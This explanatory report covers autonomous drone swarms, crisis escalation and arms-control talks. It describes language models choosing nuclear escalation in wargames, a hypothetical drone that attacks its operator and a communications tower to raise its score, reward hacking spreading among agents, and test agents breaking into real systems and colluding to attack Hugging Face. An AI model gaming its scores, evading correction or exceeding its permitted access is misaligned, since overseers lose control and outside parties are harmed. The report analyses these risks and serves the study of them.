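*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame in which people played countries with automated forces. The speed of these forces led to escalation that nobody intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to show resolve, much as a government might put its troops on alert. This is worrying because it removes people from the decisions when the other side is most nervous. Wong and colleagues add that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, particularly signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

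This is the most direct evidence about automated forces in a crisis, but it comes from one exploratory game. Because the forces existed only within the game, it can't show how often real software would cause a flash war, only that people who think carefully about such crises find one plausible.

A more recent game dealt with collisions, which have already happened between the US Navy's own drone boats. The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, had experts consider what might happen as the United States and China fill the Pacific with uncrewed craft. According to Breaking Defense (2024), the resulting report urged Washington to take the lead on rules for avoiding collisions that could escalate. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* suggests a formal agreement, modelled on the one for incidents between warships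 at sea.

### Wargames with language models

Other researchers have put large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, in charge of countries in war games. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the closest of these studies to the subject of swarms, because its crisis centres on an accident with an autonomous weapon. An American carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The players first recommend rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Whatever they recommend, the president uses the weapon, which misfires and kills Chinese militia members. The players must then plan a response.

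The researchers gave this crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and separately had three OpenAI models simulate such teams, with 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the new weapon do the targeting. Telling the models the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at the Chinese boats, perhaps because protecting American lives came first on the list.

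However, the game couldn't produce an escalation spiral, because what players did in the first move had no effect on the second. It measured how aggressive the models were, not what would happen if two of them kept responding to each other.

Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes 2024 simulations in which Rivera and colleagues had eight imaginary countries deal with one another while one of five models made their decisions. All five models escalated at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence, including nuclear attacks.

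Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, got more alarming results in 2026 when he had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing nuclear powers, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that battlefield nuclear weapons appeared in 95% of the games and threats of all-out nuclear attack in 76%. The models had eight ways to back down, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and used none of them in 21 games, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). They did sometimes reduce the violence, and the other side de-escalated 25% of the time after a nuclear strike.

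*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes a much simpler game in which models repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ends the game. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in conflict. Many of the attacks came early, so the models were often choosing war at the outset rather than escalating gradually. Letting them communicate made simultaneous attacks less common.

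These results depend heavily on the set-up. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis, or running it again, changed what the models decided. The games also involve a different task from flying a swarm, since a drone that has to dodge or shoot within two seconds doesn't need a language model to write out a strategy first. They are more relevant to what might happen after swarms clash, if leaders in a hurry asked such a model for advice.

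### Whether uncrewed losses calm a crisis

Drones could also make escalation less likely, because losing one doesn't kill anybody on board. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump prepared a retaliatory strike but called it off, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. One case can't prove much, and Trump may have had other reasons, but he probably wouldn't have said this if the aircraft had carried a crew and they had died.

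Altmann and Sauer report a similar argument, that because a drone has no instinct for self-preservation, designers can make it wait before it shoots back. RAND's wargame offers some indirect support, suggesting that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, probably in part because killing people raises the stakes. If so, governments should also find it easier to overlook the loss of a drone.

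But governments may take more risks with drones because no crew is in danger. Altmann and Sauer cite wargames in which uncrewed systems made leaders more willing to use force. If crewed patrols lead to ten clashes a year, each with a 10% chance of escalating, there will be an average of one escalation a year. If replacing the crews with drones halves that chance but triples the number of clashes, the average rises to 30 × 5% = 1.5. Nobody has good figures for either effect, so it isn't clear which is larger.

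The calming effect also depends on a person having time to decide that a lost drone isn't worth a war, and Trump had hours. If Iran's missile had triggered an automatic counterattack, the drone's lack of a crew would have mattered only if the software had been written to take it into account. A swarm may also attack targets that have crews. If a drone hits a ship and kills sailors, their government is unlikely to care that the attacker lost only machines.

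## Whether a swarm's software could pursue goals of its own

Nobody has shown that a drone or a swarm has adopted a goal of its own and resisted correction. The software that flies today's swarms is too simple to do that, but some of the software that armies now want to put in charge of swarms may not be. The evidence for taking the idea seriously comes from AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on computers, and none of it involves drones.

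### Controllers that react and models that plan

Present swarms rely heavily on flocking rules, task auctions and image recognition. All three can fail badly, but none includes any representation of the operator's power to stop the mission. An auction program can't compare a future in which the drones land with one in which they keep flying, so it can't prefer the second. Coordination alone is therefore not enough to produce Klare's "group-mind".

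A general AI model can plan toward a goal given in words by writing out steps, carrying out the first, checking the result and revising the rest. Suppose a commander orders such a model to keep a bridge closed until noon. It might work out that enemy engineers will try to repair the bridge, that the drones will need fresh batteries by ten, and that an order to withdraw at eleven would let the enemy across. In the third inference, a human order is an obstacle to the goal. A well-trained model would still withdraw when told to, but only software that can draw this inference could have a reason to disobey. Learned flight policies can develop odd behaviors in training, but they don't reason about who might switch them off.

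Wood and his colleagues treat swarm control and the language models that draft commanders' briefings as separate kinds of military AI with separate problems, but some companies are now combining them. According to New Atlas, older autonomous systems follow elaborate if-then flowcharts, unlike Fury, a product of the American start-up Scout AI. Fury uses a vision-language-action model, which, as Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* explains, turns video of a robot's surroundings and a written instruction directly into commands for the robot. In a demonstration that TechSpot describes, people set the goal, and Scout AI's agents then drove an off-road vehicle to a chosen point, launched drones from it and destroyed an unarmed test truck without human intervention.

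Such models no longer need to run in a data centre. In 2014 an operator and a few hand-written flight routines controlled a drone, according to Krishnan and Ting, but by 2026 a drone could carry a vision and language model on board.

### Language models between commanders and swarms

The Pentagon's $100 million competition for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is the clearest public plan to put a language model between a commander and a swarm. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) asks for software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for a fleet. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs one of the groups behind the competition, wants commanders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. He calls the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always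 understand what the system is doing and why.

How much this software would decide depends on the order. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes example orders from the guidance for bidders. An order to put five craft in a diagonal line leaves the software almost nothing to decide. An order to hold position unless a threat crosses a certain line requires the software to judge what counts as a threat. If a commander states only a desired effect, the software has to work out most of the plan.

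The guidance also calls for the orchestrator to keep working with an intermittent connection, and perhaps eventually without cloud access. Bidders should give operators a realistic picture of communications, "preventing false assumptions of control". Such a picture would have helped the commanders in OFFSET when their display fell half a minute behind.

OpenAI's part in the competition seems narrow. Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that its model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting. The report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), adds that the companies would get only an open-source model, not OpenAI's most advanced ones. A diagram in one bid puts OpenAI's software between the human and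 the machine, in a section labelled "Orchestrator", which is consistent with translation. A translator can still do harm without a goal of its own, through a malfunction such as dropping the word "not" from an order.

Outsiders often struggle to tell whether people or software make a swarm's decisions. In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video of a test in which one "brain" drone led three attack drones against simulated tanks. The narrator said that the brain drone would identify the targets, but Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human had designated them.

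The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, is also using AI agents for targeting at headquarters. Its *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and present commanders with options within seconds. The department says Agent Network doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. If that's true, the more immediate danger is that commanders will approve options faster than they can judge them, and so be in control in name only.

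These projects are moving quickly. An internal Pentagon memo set near-term deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). But until the department publishes the results of the Orchestrator competition, outsiders can't tell whether the best entries only translate orders or also plan how to carry them out.

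### The drone that "killed" its operator

The most famous story about a drone pursuing its own goals describes a test that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, and Willison (2023) preserves the society's original summary. In the "simulated test", a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human giving the final go or no-go. Because training had reinforced destroying the sites, the software treated each "no-go" as interference and attacked the operator. After the drone learned not to attack the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

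The Air Force soon denied that the test had taken place, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", he said in the statement Gizmodo reproduced, explaining that the outcome was plausible anyway. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* has a fuller version, which adds that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated".

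The story still spread as fact. Asia Times presented it as a "startling simulation" and ran it below a picture whose caption states that autonomous drones have shown they can act against their operators' wishes. The story is evidence only of what one officer found plausible.

### When the score differs from the goal

However, the mechanism in Hamilton's story is real. Developers train many AI systems by scoring their behavior and adjusting them to raise the score. If the score doesn't match what the developers want, training can produce a system that scores well in an unwanted way, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known example from a boat-racing game, in which the software learned to keep collecting the same targets for points and never finished the race.

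Suppose Hamilton's drone faces ten missile sites, each worth 10 points, and its operator forbids attacks on four of them.

| What the drone does | Score |
|---|---|
| Obeys | 60 |
| Kills the operator and destroys all ten sites | 100 |
| The same, after the designers add a 50-point penalty for killing the operator | 50 |
| Destroys the tower and then all ten sites | 100 |

The penalty makes killing the operator worse than obeying, but it doesn't apply to attacking the tower. In general, a drone raises its score by disabling a source of orders whenever the forbidden targets are worth more points than the penalty for disabling it. The designers could also penalise attacks on the tower, but they would have to think of every such loophole. They would do better to give points only for approved targets. Obeying would then still earn 60 points, and a drone that had cut itself off from approval would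 earn no further points.

The drone in the story also had a strange design, because it could fire without permission. If a drone's warhead unlocks only when it receives a coded "go", killing the operator or destroying the tower leaves it locked. This works whatever the software has learned, as long as the software can't issue the code itself. As with other such locks, though, a jammer can disarm the drone by blocking the signal.

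A drone that learned only by trial and error would also be unlikely to discover that destroying a communications tower could stop its operator's orders, unless its training simulation included a tower it could destroy and cut off the orders when it did. Most simulations for teaching drones to fly together don't need these features. A general model might not need such practice, since it could infer from its earlier training that a destroyed tower sends no orders.

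People gave Hamilton's imaginary drone the goal of destroying missile sites, so strictly speaking the goal is not its own. The drone resists correction because correction lowers its score. This makes the fear more plausible than it sounds in films, because a machine could resist human control without hating people, simply by pursuing the goal they gave it too single-mindedly.

### Cheating that spreads between software agents

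*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on how such behaviour spreads through a group. It reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, in which every task was a programming problem. One of the tests that checked the agents' code was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could honestly accept the failure or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code tailored to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

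| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when no honest agent warned them, 12 after one warning and two after a second. These figures come from separate experiments, so the exact gaps matter less than the pattern.

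The most important result for swarms is that the same model behaved differently in a group. An engineer who tested one agent alone would have seen it cheat 7% of the time and might have approved it. Verbruggen's warning that checking drones individually doesn't show how the swarm will behave therefore seems to apply to language models as well as to flocking rules.

But AI agents don't always copy the cheating they see. The model Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It would be rash to rank companies on this result, though, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival from OpenAI. In a study of AI agents working on mathematical proofs, tbreak reports, about 24% audited fakes, warned their peers or filed complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

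None of these agents controlled an aircraft, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents were also cheating at the task people had given them, which is very different from choosing a new task.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests in which they had to find a hidden piece of information. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

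The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. One concluded it was in a replica of the whole internet, then stopped when it recognised its mistake. Another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

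Anthropic calls this recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them carry on. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no coordination between agents in these four incidents. Anthropic was judging its own models, though it has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate. The assessment leaves out a separate case, described in Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, in which the UK's AI Security Institute reported that copies of Mythos 5 coordinated across test runs.

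A larger incident at OpenAI more closely resembles what people fear from swarms. In July 2026, its agents, which were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests, found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 of them helped one another cheat, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Greenblatt (2026). Some agents called the group a "swarm". One of the causes OpenAI lists is that agents adopted goals from one another. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began to gather access and information that might help the group.

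That is the best evidence so far that a group of AI agents can drift from its instructions, but the drift had limits. Anderson points out that the group as a whole remained focused on getting the answers to its tests. Most of the agents already had the correct answer but kept going for days, without gaining anything, because they had wrongly concluded that the scoring required more. They were also running with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public models.

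Anderson nevertheless expects rogue groups to become more ambitious. He argues that an agent with a large goal has more reason to recruit others because it needs more help, and that when people shut some groups down, the most persistent are likely to survive. He admits that the OpenAI incident gives only mixed support for this. The argument also depends on people repeatedly letting such groups form, which an army is less likely to do with armed drones than a laboratory is with software tests.

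Training AI agents to cooperate may create a more immediate problem. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that training agents to work for other agents may also teach them to comply with requests from any peer, including one that is misbehaving. Designers of drone swarms would want their drones to be similarly cooperative. If each drone had its own language model and readily took instructions from the others, the swarm would coordinate well, but one drone's mistaken plan could also spread easily.

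Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each, while a small attack drone flies for about 15 minutes. A drone in the air would have little time for the persistence seen in the incidents, but an orchestrator on a server could direct one batch of drones after another for days. If independent goals ever become a problem for swarms, they are therefore more likely to arise in the software that gives the orders than in the drones.

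### What a disobedient swarm would need

Even if an armed swarm's software had its own goals, the swarm would need power, munitions, repairs and communications to keep fighting for long against its owner's wishes. At present people provide all four. They charge the batteries, fit the warheads, replace broken propellers, and run the radios and servers. If they stopped, the swarm could not keep fighting after its current flight, unless it could land and wait.

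Repair is easy to overlook, but it may be the hardest of these to do without. Suppose a swarm of 50 reusable drones somehow has unlimited power and munitions but loses 10% of its remaining drones on every flight, to crashes and enemy fire. After ten flights about 17 are left, and after twenty about six. However long it keeps going, its drones will make only about 500 flights between them, because

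total flights = number of drones ÷ share lost per flight = 50 ÷ 0.1

If machines could repair half the losses, the total would double to 1,000. The total would be unlimited only if they could replace every loss.

Automation may gradually weaken this dependence on people. Soldier Systems Daily reports that in November 2026 an uncrewed Black Hawk helicopter designed to carry supplies took part in another demonstration of autonomous flight. The Washington Times (2026) reports that American soldiers can 3D-print replacement drone parts in the field. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* gives one office responsibility for both swarming software and logistical support to uncrewed systems. None of this removes people yet. The helicopter flew under remote supervision, somebody has to fit the printed parts, and the office hasn't necessarily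 connected the swarming software to the logistical support.

Still, each further step would be easy to justify. A machine that changes batteries relieves a crew of the night shift, and an uncrewed supply helicopter keeps pilots away from enemy fire. Chin and colleagues describe research on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose their influence through many small steps of automation rather than a sudden takeover. An army could lose its ability to cut off a swarm's supplies in the same way, even though no one decided to give that ability up.

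People who could stop a swarm by withholding their labour may still fail to do so. A soldier who loads batteries at a depot may not know what the drones did on their last flight. If the orchestrator also writes the supply requests, the soldier sees only an order for forty batteries. A swarm's dependence on human labour protects people only if somebody in the supply chain knows what the swarm is doing and has the authority to refuse.

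Full independence is much further off, because batteries, explosives and computer chips come from factories and mines that employ a great many people. No swarm could replace those, so people could eventually stop any swarm by cutting off its supplies. But a depot may hold enough supplies for weeks, and a swarm could do terrible harm in that time. Dependence on human suppliers is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a permanent machine rebellion than a disaster that lasts a few days.

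Where the orchestrator runs also affects how it can be stopped. On a server at headquarters, it can keep planning for as long as the server has power, but someone can cut that power. The Pentagon's guidance says the orchestrator may eventually have to run on the drones themselves. Nobody could then cut its power during a flight, but each copy would stop when its drone's battery ran out.

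## What governments, campaigners and experts conclude, and the rules they have made

The official debate about autonomous weapons is mostly about whether a commander can foresee what a weapon will hit, limit where and when it operates, and answer for the result. These concerns are far more ordinary than a swarm with goals of its own, and the draft rules diplomats were working from in December 2025 don't mention swarms. Some objections to these weapons would apply even if every drone did exactly what its commander expected, so opposition to armed swarms isn't always evidence that people will lose control of them.

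### Objections that perfect control wouldn't answer

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because other targets can stop being lawful while a weapon is on its way. For example, an enemy may lawfully attack a civilian bus that soldiers have borrowed, but a drone that arrives after they have returned it would kill ordinary passengers.

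The ban on unpredictable weapons is based on evidence about control, so in principle it could stop applying to a particular swarm if verification improved. The ban on targeting people is based partly on a prediction about compliance with the law. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ban is also based on a moral objection that better cameras or software wouldn't resolve. *Preserving human control over the use of force*, a May 2025 statement by the ICRC's president, warns of a world in which machines "choose who lives and who dies".

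Heyns (2013), a UN investigator, asked in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* whether armed robots could obey the law. He then argued that even if they could, they might be unacceptable because nobody would be properly accountable and because robots shouldn't have the power of life and death over people.

The moral objection to autonomous swarms is separate from the problem of control. The objection would apply in full to a swarm that hunted enemy soldiers, even if it never mistook a civilian for a soldier and always returned when its commander recalled it, so that control was not a problem. A swarm that attacked unstaffed radar stations on an empty island and sometimes flew off in the wrong direction would pose a control problem but raise hardly any moral objection.

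Responsibility is a harder case. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control. If so, better control would also remove part of the objection about responsibility. Heller would reply that the people who set the targeting rules are already responsible. Either way, the Stop Killer Robots coalition wants to ban weapons that target people. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), it worries that the talks have focused so much on legal compliance that states may play down the wider importance of human control.

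Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" for them, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The US government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Amodei's judgement is more credible because he knows these models well and the refusal harmed his company. But it concerns general AI models, not the simpler software that coordinates most swarms now.

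Research institutes tend to publish analysis rather than take positions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2021) stated in its report on autonomous weapons and the law of war that the views were the authors' and not the institute's. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, in a study for the UN's disarmament institute, found no swarm design that was best in every respect. This supports judging designs individually more than it supports a single verdict on all swarms.

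### States that think existing law is enough

Russia's delegate said in September 2026 that the country sees no convincing argument for new bans or restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. It has sent drones without radios into Ukraine, so it evidently doesn't think human control requires being able to recall a weapon.

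The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, Varella reports. Israel considers existing law sufficient for any weapon with autonomous functions.

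The legal argument that existing law is enough is stronger than campaigners sometimes allow. The law of war already forbids attacks whose effects a commander can't limit as the law requires, so launching a swarm over a town may already be illegal if nobody can confine it to military targets. But the rule doesn't specify how a commander should find out whether a swarm is that unpredictable, or how much testing is enough. Those who want new rules mostly want them to settle such practical questions.

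The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) takes a middle position. It accepts that a well-designed weapon could distinguish military from civilian targets. But it thinks only people can judge whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate, so it considers some human control essential. It also says the weapon's actions must be predictable and users must be able to adjust them.

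### What American policy requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the best-known national rule on autonomous weapons. It aims to make "unintended engagements", or attacks on targets that nobody meant to hit, less likely and less harmful, but it doesn't ban the weapons. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the causes of failure listed in the 2012 version, which include human error, coding errors, poor communications and enemy cyberattacks. Most of the known accidents with drone boats would fit that list.

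The directive requires developers to test hardware and software, and the weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive also requires training that explains the weapon's limitations and controls that trained operators can easily understand. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) adds that commanders must use the weapons with appropriate care and in line with the law of war.

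The requirement in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) most relevant to swarms is the one on ending an attack. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

Suppose a commander sends forty drones to hunt tanks for twenty minutes inside a square ten kilometres wide. After twenty minutes, the directive requires any drone still searching to break off or ask for new instructions. A jammed drone can't ask, so it must break off. This is a sensible safeguard against a swarm that outlasts its mission. But if the enemy surrenders after five minutes, this requirement alone doesn't guarantee that anyone can call the drones back, and the switch-off procedures the directive also requires don't help if the drones are jammed.

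On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the order as aiming to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter, Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. There seems to be no public sign yet of a revised directive. If the new version cuts testing, it will weaken the safeguard that swarms need most, because engineers can't certify a swarm by checking its drones individually.

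### What the UN experts agreed

On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a UN group of governmental experts adopted a non-binding set of elements for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft, shows how detailed the experts' ideas on control had become. It asked states to:

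- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.

These measures closely match the engineering safeguards that suit swarms, such as timers, boundaries and warhead locks. The draft allowed self-deactivation in place of a working radio link, so a drone with a ten-minute timer might comply even if nobody could recall it before it shut down.

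The final text kept the principle that compliance with the law requires "control and human judgment", along with some measures for exercising them. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. This is a serious loss for swarms, since unpredictability is the main technical objection to them. Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on weakening the text. France later said that limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission were among the points that were missing or needed more work.

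The negotiators also argued about the number of attacks, which a revised wording had left out. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked to restore it, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Norway argued that a weapon should need fresh authorisation after a certain number of attacks.

Limiting how many strikes a swarm can make without new approval could save many lives. If fifty drones with one warhead each share a fault but need new approval after every ten strikes, somebody has a chance to notice the fault after ten wrong strikes instead of fifty. But a jammed drone can't count the other drones' strikes. The designer could avoid this problem by unlocking only ten warheads at launch and requiring a person to send a code to unlock the rest.

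### Careful commanders and capable ones

Much of the September argument was about what "control" means in law. Hardly anyone demanded that a person constantly steer the weapon. The ICRC said the law requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in a particular attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. That interpretation suits swarms, because nobody can steer fifty drones one by one.

One proposed wording allowed people to exercise control indirectly, "provided they determine" that the use of the weapon will comply with the law. Pakistan's delegate objected that a state could satisfy this rule by making that judgement in good faith beforehand, regardless of whether it could restrain the weapon afterwards. The delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is the ability to act.

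Ireland proposed that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. An officer who spends all evening checking a route and then launches drones without radios at a depot 100 kilometres away would lack that capacity. Despite this care, the officer could not stop the attack if refugees reached the depot an hour later. Singapore objected that Ireland's proposal would be impossible to follow in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway answered that people need this capacity only when the law requires a judgement, which can include when circumstances change during the attack. Singapore's objection has merit for air defence, but it applies poorly to a swarm that searches for an hour, because its operators would have time to intervene if they had a link.

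Some campaigners want a stricter standard. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for Sharkey's arms control committee, divide human control into five levels. At the first, a person picks the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program chooses and a person must approve. At the fourth, the program attacks unless a person stops it, and at the fifth, no person is involved. They would require one of the first two levels by default, with specific exceptions. That would rule out most uses of a swarm that finds many separate targets quickly, unless the army had enough staff to choose them all.

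Turkey stated for the record that the agreed wording creates no new legal standard. Therefore, although many states and campaigners still demand meaningful human control, no binding rule requires it of any army.

### The November conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on rules. The conference works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. On 21 November it agreed on two more years of work to "elaborate" an instrument, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

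The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

Supporters of a treaty have another route. Stop Killer Robots says that under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the members, at least 65, can call a negotiating conference. Human Rights Watch counted 70 members in favour of moving to negotiations in September, so there may already be enough votes. But such a treaty wouldn't bind the United States or Russia unless they joined it, and their armies' swarms are among those that matter most.

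The American and Chinese leaders also discussed AI that month, in Shenzhen. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Even if both governments mean it, "involved" is a weak requirement, because it could describe a person who studies each target for ten minutes or one who launches the weapon and doesn't supervise it afterwards.

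### One weapon or fifty

Rules written for a single weapon become ambiguous when fifty weapons act together. The December draft defined an autonomous weapon system as a combination of "one or more weapons" and other components, so a whole swarm could count as one system. But a state could argue that each drone is a separate system. If the rules allow ten attacks per system, a swarm of fifty reusable drones could make ten attacks under the first reading and 500 under the second. A treaty meant to cover swarms should set limits for the group as well as for each drone.

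The agreed definition may also leave out some swarms. It depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. But according to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that the definition treats a category of targets differently from a specific group that people have picked out themselves. A swarm that an operator sends to find "tanks" is therefore an autonomous weapon. If the operator identifies one particular column of tanks and the drones only divide it up among themselves, the swarm apparently isn't one. That distinction makes sense as long as the drones attack only that column, but it becomes a problem if they lose sight of it and find another.

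An army might get legal approval for a swarm of eight drones and later launch eighty with the same software. The larger swarm may behave quite differently even though each drone is unchanged. The draft called for a new review after any modification that significantly affected how a weapon selects targets or what effects it has, but it didn't say whether adding drones counts as a modification. The United States and France listed reviews of modified weapons among the questions that still need work.

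### Whether anyone could check

Some breaches would leave physical evidence. Ukrainian specialists could see that captured V2Us had no radio, and they could determine what the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had been trained to recognise. But nobody can tell from a wreck how long an operator thought about a target.

Software makes checking even harder. Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only military policy keeps a person involved, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. An inspector might find that fifty drones need human approval, and somebody could change that setting the next day. Turkey has also insisted that nothing in the UN text should require states to share source code or training data.

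The December draft relied on states to investigate and report incidents through their own procedures, and gave outsiders no right to inspect. The United States has suggested that governments voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law to these weapons. This could spread good practice among armies that already want it, but it wouldn't expose cheating.

Compliance with rules on production and sales might be easier to check, because companies advertise their products and customs officers can open crates. Under one paragraph of the December draft, states were not to make, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that couldn't be used lawfully. The chair removed that paragraph from the revised draft a day before the experts adopted their report, and Cuba, Chile and New Zealand objected or expressed regret, according to the United Nations transcript.
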